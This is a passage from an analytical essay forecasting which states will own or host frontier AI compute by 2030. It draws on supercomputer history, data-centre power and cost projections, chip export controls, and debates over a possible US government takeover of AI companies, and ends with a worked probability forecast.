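That is five times what Apertus used. Switzerland could not have matched Grok 4's total training compute, which would have taken Alps nearly four years, but it could have trained a much larger model than Apertus. On the same assumptions, El Capitan could do about a quarter of Grok 4's total in 90 days.

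National computing centres rarely give one team the whole machine for long. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. If all the projects had run at once and shared the machine equally, each would have had about five chips. Dividing a machine among many projects is a sensible way to support science, and some of these projects built British language models, but a frontier developer concentrates its chips on a few large runs.

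Public developers also have less data than companies. The Apertus team used only publicly available text and removed material from websites that had opted out of AI training, even if they opted out after the text was collected. That made the model easier to use lawfully but lowered its quality somewhat. Companies can also learn from the requests of hundreds of millions of users.

Much of the progress since 2024 has come from training done after the initial training, in which a model practises long mathematics and programming problems and learns from its correct answers. This takes more computing, automatic ways to check answers, and engineers with recent experience, whom AI companies pay far more than a university can. The Apertus team left most of this training for later versions.

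Most governments were not trying to build the world's best model. CNAS finds that many adapt an existing model to their own languages, culture and specialist fields, at a fraction of the cost. Of the 25 projects that name the model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama. CNAS also finds that these governments mainly want to be able to run and change the model without a foreign company's permission. Apertus succeeded by that standard because its developers published the model along with its training data and methods.

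State-backed supercomputers may contribute more by helping companies get started. When the French company Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy, for computing resources. Mistral then raised private money and trained much larger models.

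## How many states will have frontier AI compute

A state can host an AI data centre, own it, or control the company that runs it. Forecasts of which states will have frontier AI compute differ partly because they count different things.

### Four forecasts

The supercomputer record suggests that several states will keep capacity near the frontier. Outright predictions of this for AI are hard to find. Phillips-Robins and colleagues come closest in a Carnegie Endowment study, where they write that no single democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They want democracies to pool land, electricity, capital and supply chains. They also think a country can change its position quickly. In their model, India would rise from fifth to second among ten countries if it built data centres a year faster. But they are advising governments rather than predicting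 that several states will stay near the frontier. They expect the gigawatt-scale sites planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier.

Researchers at CNAS describe a world in which only the United States and China have frontier compute. They say 90% of it is in those two countries, but this figure comes from the 2025 dataset of Pilz and colleagues, so it is not separate evidence. They also find it hard to envision any government computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

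Pilz and colleagues themselves provide the best basis for a forecast in which companies hold the compute and states are their customers or hosts. They expect the United States to keep its lead because American companies dominate AI development, cloud computing and chip design. American companies helped develop 338 of 476 notable AI models and trained 18 of the 25 largest. The researchers consider most foreign government projects small by comparison. If public and company machines returned to their growth rates of 2019 to 2025, the leading public machine would fall from 4% of the largest company site's capacity in late 2026 to about 1% by mid-2030:

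4% × (1.9 / 2.7)^3.6 ≈ 1%

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge through "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He expects alarming demonstrations of AI to convince officials that it is a decisive military technology. The leading companies would then "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

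In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner's essay makes a weaker claim, that the arrangement would probably resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which remain private companies.

These forecasts overlap. If American companies own most of the leading sites and build some of them in the Persian Gulf, several countries will host frontier compute, but companies from one country will control most of it.

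### The projection to 2030

Pilz and colleagues extended the trends of 2019 to 2025 and projected that the leading site in June 2030 would have 2 million chips with the computing power of 20 million H100s. The hardware would cost $200 billion and the site would draw 9 gigawatts. At about $10 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and power equipment would add $90 billion, for a total of $290 billion.

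One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Figures Epoch AI collected put peak electricity demand at 7 gigawatts in New Zealand and 19 gigawatts in the Netherlands, so a single site would need more power than New Zealand and about half as much as the Netherlands.

So far the projection has been too low. For June 2026 it gave 500,000 H100-equivalents, 600 megawatts and $14 billion of hardware. Meta's Prometheus site had already reached 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 reached about 1.1 million that summer, nearly a year ahead of the projection, with hardware that cost roughly $20 billion. By November, an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Colossus 2 in power capacity, at 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power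 capacity, 2026* (2026). The projection did not reach a gigawatt until June 2027.

Construction plans suggest that the leading site's power will grow more slowly from here. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in spring 2028, which would mean doubling about every 17 months, compared with every ten months since mid-2024. At that slower rate, the leading site would draw about 6 gigawatts in June 2030, or more than 20 if growth went back to doubling every ten months. The projected 9 gigawatts is therefore a reasonable middle value with a very wide range around it.

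Companies may also build less than they plan. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that operators will use only a quarter of the power planned for proposed sites above 100 megawatts. It estimates that half of these sites will be built and that half of those will reach their planned capacity. Epoch AI's list should be more reliable because it includes only sites where construction has started.

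Pilz and colleagues consider power the main obstacle to a site this large and think companies may spread training over several sites instead. A 9-gigawatt site might then never be built, but a country that wanted to compete would still need the same total capacity.

### Which countries could afford it

Running at 9 gigawatts all year, the projected site would use

9 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 79 terawatt-hours

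The table compares this and the $290 billion cost with five national economies, then repeats the comparison for a site one tenth as large. The GDP (2025) and electricity generation (2024) figures are rounded.

| | GDP, $ trillion | Full site, share of GDP | One tenth, share of GDP | Electricity, terawatt-hours | Full site, share of electricity | One tenth, share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
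| United States | 31 | 0.9% | 0.09% | 4,400 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| China | 19.5 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Germany | 5.0 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 490 | 16% | 1.6% |
| Japan | 4.3 | 6.7% | 0.7% | 1,000 | 8% | 0.8% |
| Britain | 4.0 | 7.3% | 0.7% | 285 | 28% | 2.8% |

The United States and China could each afford a full-sized site, though China would struggle to get enough chips. A site would cost Germany, Japan or Britain 6% to 7% of a year's GDP, and it is hard to imagine any of them spending that much outside a war. The European Union has a GDP of about $21 trillion and could afford a site about as easily as China, if its governments could agree on where to put it.

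All five countries could pay for a site one tenth as large, especially if they spread its $29 billion cost over several years. But a single ministry could no longer pay for it from its ordinary budget. Germany would spend about 50 times what JUPITER cost, and Japan would spend nearly 30 times the share of GDP it spent on Fugaku.

Getting electricity to the site could be harder than generating it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list grid connection waits of up to seven years in Germany, five to seven in Britain and more than five around Tokyo, compared with one to three in the United States. On-site gas turbines can save a year or more, but they work best for sites of a few hundred megawatts.

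### Who pays, and how fast the bill grows

Governments paid for nearly all the leading supercomputers, but companies are paying for the leading AI sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the 2026 data centre spending of America's largest technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. That is more than twice the projected cost of the leading site in 2030. The companies choose where to build the leading sites, so considerably fewer governments are likely to own one.

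Rapid growth lowers the number of states further, because a government that reaches the frontier will not stay there long. The top Linpack score has grown 1.19-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a supercomputer with a tenth of the leader's speed takes four years to fall to a twentieth. Leading AI sites grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, a rate at which the same drop would take nine months. If costs kept rising 1.9-fold a year, a tenth of the leading site would cost $29 billion in 2030 and about $55 billion in 2031.

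Cost does not explain why no government has a near-frontier AI site today, however. One tenth of Colossus 2 is about 110,000 H100-equivalents. Finland's LUMI-AI will provide an estimated 41,000 for €388 million, so at the same price the larger site would cost

€388 million × (110,000 / 41,000) ≈ €1 billion

Japan spent more than that on the K computer. Several governments could therefore have afforded to be near the frontier in 2026. If the leading sites stopped growing for a few years, some of those governments could catch up. The forecast depends heavily on whether investors keep paying for larger sites. Based on a study of Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI judged in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

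### Whether second place is useful

A weather centre with one tenth of the leader's speed can still produce a good forecast. A company selling the tenth-best AI model may find few customers, because users can switch to a better one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss how many developers the market could support in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They point out that if AI revenue is more than double the cost of training, two projects can split it and both cover their costs. More generally, if total revenue is R, the cost of each project is C, and n projects share the revenue equally, each breaks even only if

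R / n ≥ C, so n ≤ R / C

Rising costs therefore reduce the number of developers unless revenue rises as fast. The formula gives the number of developers, not countries, and every developer could be American.

Military rivalry could make second place worth even less. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could decide a war. If officials came to believe this, the United States and China would pay almost anything to be first, but a medium-sized country with no chance of being first would have less reason to compete.

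Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the best reason for such a country to buy computers anyway. A foreign supplier might restrict access to AI in a crisis, and a government cannot stockpile AI services as it can oil. But keeping essential services running requires only enough chips to run a good existing model, far fewer than it takes to train the next one. Fear of losing access should therefore lead many states to buy moderately large AI sites, but it should bring few of them near the frontier.

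### Whether the parts are for sale

Germany and Finland are near the supercomputing frontier because they could buy American chips. States can also buy American chips for AI, so more of them could have a near-frontier site. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the world would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030. A site one tenth the size of the leading site would need 200,000 chips, less than 3% of the lower estimate. The lower estimate is already out of date, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia and Huawei alone to make 7.4 million chips in 2026.

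US permission to buy chips is a bigger obstacle than the supply of chips. Pilz and colleagues note that the United States could block chip sales to foreign projects that threatened its dominance. An order for 200,000 chips would attract much more attention in Washington than the 24,000 that went into JUPITER. American companies design most AI chips, though factories in Taiwan make them. China is the only other country whose companies design AI chips in large numbers, and they cannot yet meet demand at home. Several states could therefore be near the frontier if the United States consents, but if it doesn't, probably only the United States and China could stay there.

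### Renting capacity and hosting sites

National supercomputing centres mostly give their machine time to scientists who apply for it, whereas AI compute has a large rental market that even leading developers rely on. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's New Carlisle site and part of Colossus 2. If a frontier developer can rent its computers, a government can too, so fewer governments will need to own a near-frontier site.

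The same market increases the number of host countries, because companies build wherever they can get power and permits. The table uses Epoch AI's June 2026 estimates for the largest sites in five countries. Under the one-tenth rule, a site needed 110,000 H100-equivalents to be near the frontier in mid-2026 and will need 370,000 in January 2028.

| Country | Largest site on the list | H100-equivalents, mid-2026 | Planned by January 2028 |
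|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2, then Meta's Hyperion | 1.1 million | 3.7 million |
| Malaysia | DayOne's Nusajaya site | 280,000 | 490,000 |
| China | Alibaba's Zhangbei site | 130,000 | No expansion listed |
| Portugal | Start Campus in Sines | 32,000 | 470,000 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | None | 2 million |

Three countries were above the line in mid-2026, and four should be above it in early 2028. China would no longer be one of them, although it probably has more total AI capacity than any country except the United States. Portugal would join because it hosts a site that Microsoft uses. Counting the countries that host large sites is therefore a poor way to measure national power over AI.

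Hosting still gives a government some influence beyond taxes and inspections, such as the power to require the owner to work with local partners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could give a country leverage like that of an oil exporter, if its threat to shut the sites down were credible. That leverage would work only once or twice, since companies would build the next site elsewhere. Malaysia's position also depends on the US government, which must license most of the advanced chips going there.

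According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), North America's share of the power proposed for new giant sites fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. These figures support a forecast that more countries will host such sites, but only weakly, because so many proposed sites are never built.

### Secrecy and the case for a takeover

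Governments have usually announced their supercomputers, even those used to design nuclear weapons, because only the calculations were secret. A gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, since anyone can buy satellite images of it. The valuable secrets in frontier AI are the training methods and the finished model, which a thief can copy. Aschenbrenner argues that a start-up cannot protect them against Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something as dangerous as superintelligence. The need to protect these secrets therefore makes a government takeover of frontier AI more likely. Secrecy hardly had this effect on supercomputers, because governments already owned most of them.

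Hadshar and Davidson disagree that a government takeover is inevitable. They think the government will want to be heavily involved, but could achieve this through defence contracts and partnerships. It could also provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. A single project would be a more tempting target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. They tentatively think that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power.

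Some American officials and advisers have moved towards Aschenbrenner's position. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which a US commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The paper suggests the president might be able to create such a program under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry.

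In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026) and called the idea a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was proposing a 5% stake in each leading company for American sovereign funds.

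Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the US government already owned shares in 40 companies by November, and sees these purchases as attempts to gain control. Adam Thierer argues against any government control of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and observes that every major technological revolution eventually produces calls for government control.

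These events make a takeover somewhat more plausible, but they are weak evidence for the one Aschenbrenner described. A 5% stake would give the public a share of the profits, but it would not let officials decide what a company trains or make its data centres state-backed. The leading American developers were still separate companies in late 2026, although the deadline in his forecast has not passed.

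No government had its own near-frontier AI site in 2026. If the US and Chinese governments took over the projects in their countries, the number of states with such sites would rise to two, while power over AI would become more concentrated. Forethought has also discussed a coalition modelled on Intelsat, through which many governments jointly owned communications satellites. Many states would then have a share in frontier compute, but there might be only one project.

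### Why one reference class is weak evidence

On nine TOP500 lists between 2002 and 2026, the number of countries near the frontier ranged from three to eight. A simple way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in all n of n independent cases, the rule gives the chance that it will happen next time as

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

With nine cases, the rule of succession gives a 10/11 chance, or 91%, that at least three countries will be near the frontier. But the nine lists come from only five periods, and lists from the same period contain mostly the same machines. Counting each period once gives 6/7, or 86%. Both figures are forecasts for the next supercomputer list. For a different technology, the whole history of supercomputing is one case, and the rule gives 2/3. The rule is crude, but it shows how much the estimate falls when the cases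 are not independent.

The choice of supercomputers may also be biased, because anyone choosing them now already knows that several countries have kept up. The number of leading countries differs for other technologies. Nine states have nuclear weapons, companies in the United States and Europe make nearly all large passenger jets, and the most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Cloud computing may be the closest match, because companies pay for it and rent it to customers. Three American companies already dominated that market in 2019. Aschenbrenner compares AI to nuclear weapons, but admits that an AI project run with private companies would be more privatised than anything else in that class.

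### An illustrative forecast

A forecaster can still use the supercomputer record by giving it a small weight. Suppose the question is which governments will have a state-backed AI site with at least one tenth of the leading site's capacity in December 2030. The forecaster makes one estimate assuming that AI will follow supercomputing and another assuming that the present pattern will continue, then averages the two, weighting each by how likely its assumption seems.

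The numbers below illustrate the method. The first column of estimates is based on the supercomputer record. The second starts from 2025, when the public sector owned about 15% of the AI capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and the United States and China hosted about 90% of the total. It also allows for a possible takeover. The first column gets a weight of 10% and the second 90%, because AI differs from supercomputing in who pays, how fast costs grow and how easy it is to rent capacity.

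| Who has a near-frontier site in 2030 | If AI follows supercomputing | If the present pattern continues | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more governments | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| One or two governments | 10% | 20% | 19% |
| Only companies, all American or Chinese | 0% | 60% | 54% |
| Only companies, including one from another country | 0% | 10% | 9% |

The top row, for example, is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10% = 18%

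The 10% in that row may be too high. If the projection to 2030 is right, a near-frontier site will need 2 million H100-equivalents, more than three times the combined minimum size of the seven planned European gigafactories. Doubling the weight on supercomputing would raise the combined figure to 26%, so at least half of the forecast comes from a comparison that may not be valid.

Changing the question matters more than changing the weights. Suppose the forecaster asks instead whether at least three countries will host a near-frontier site, whoever owns it. Three already did in mid-2026, and companies plan to build more, so 80% is a reasonable estimate even if the present pattern continues. The combined figure is then

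0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 80% = 81%
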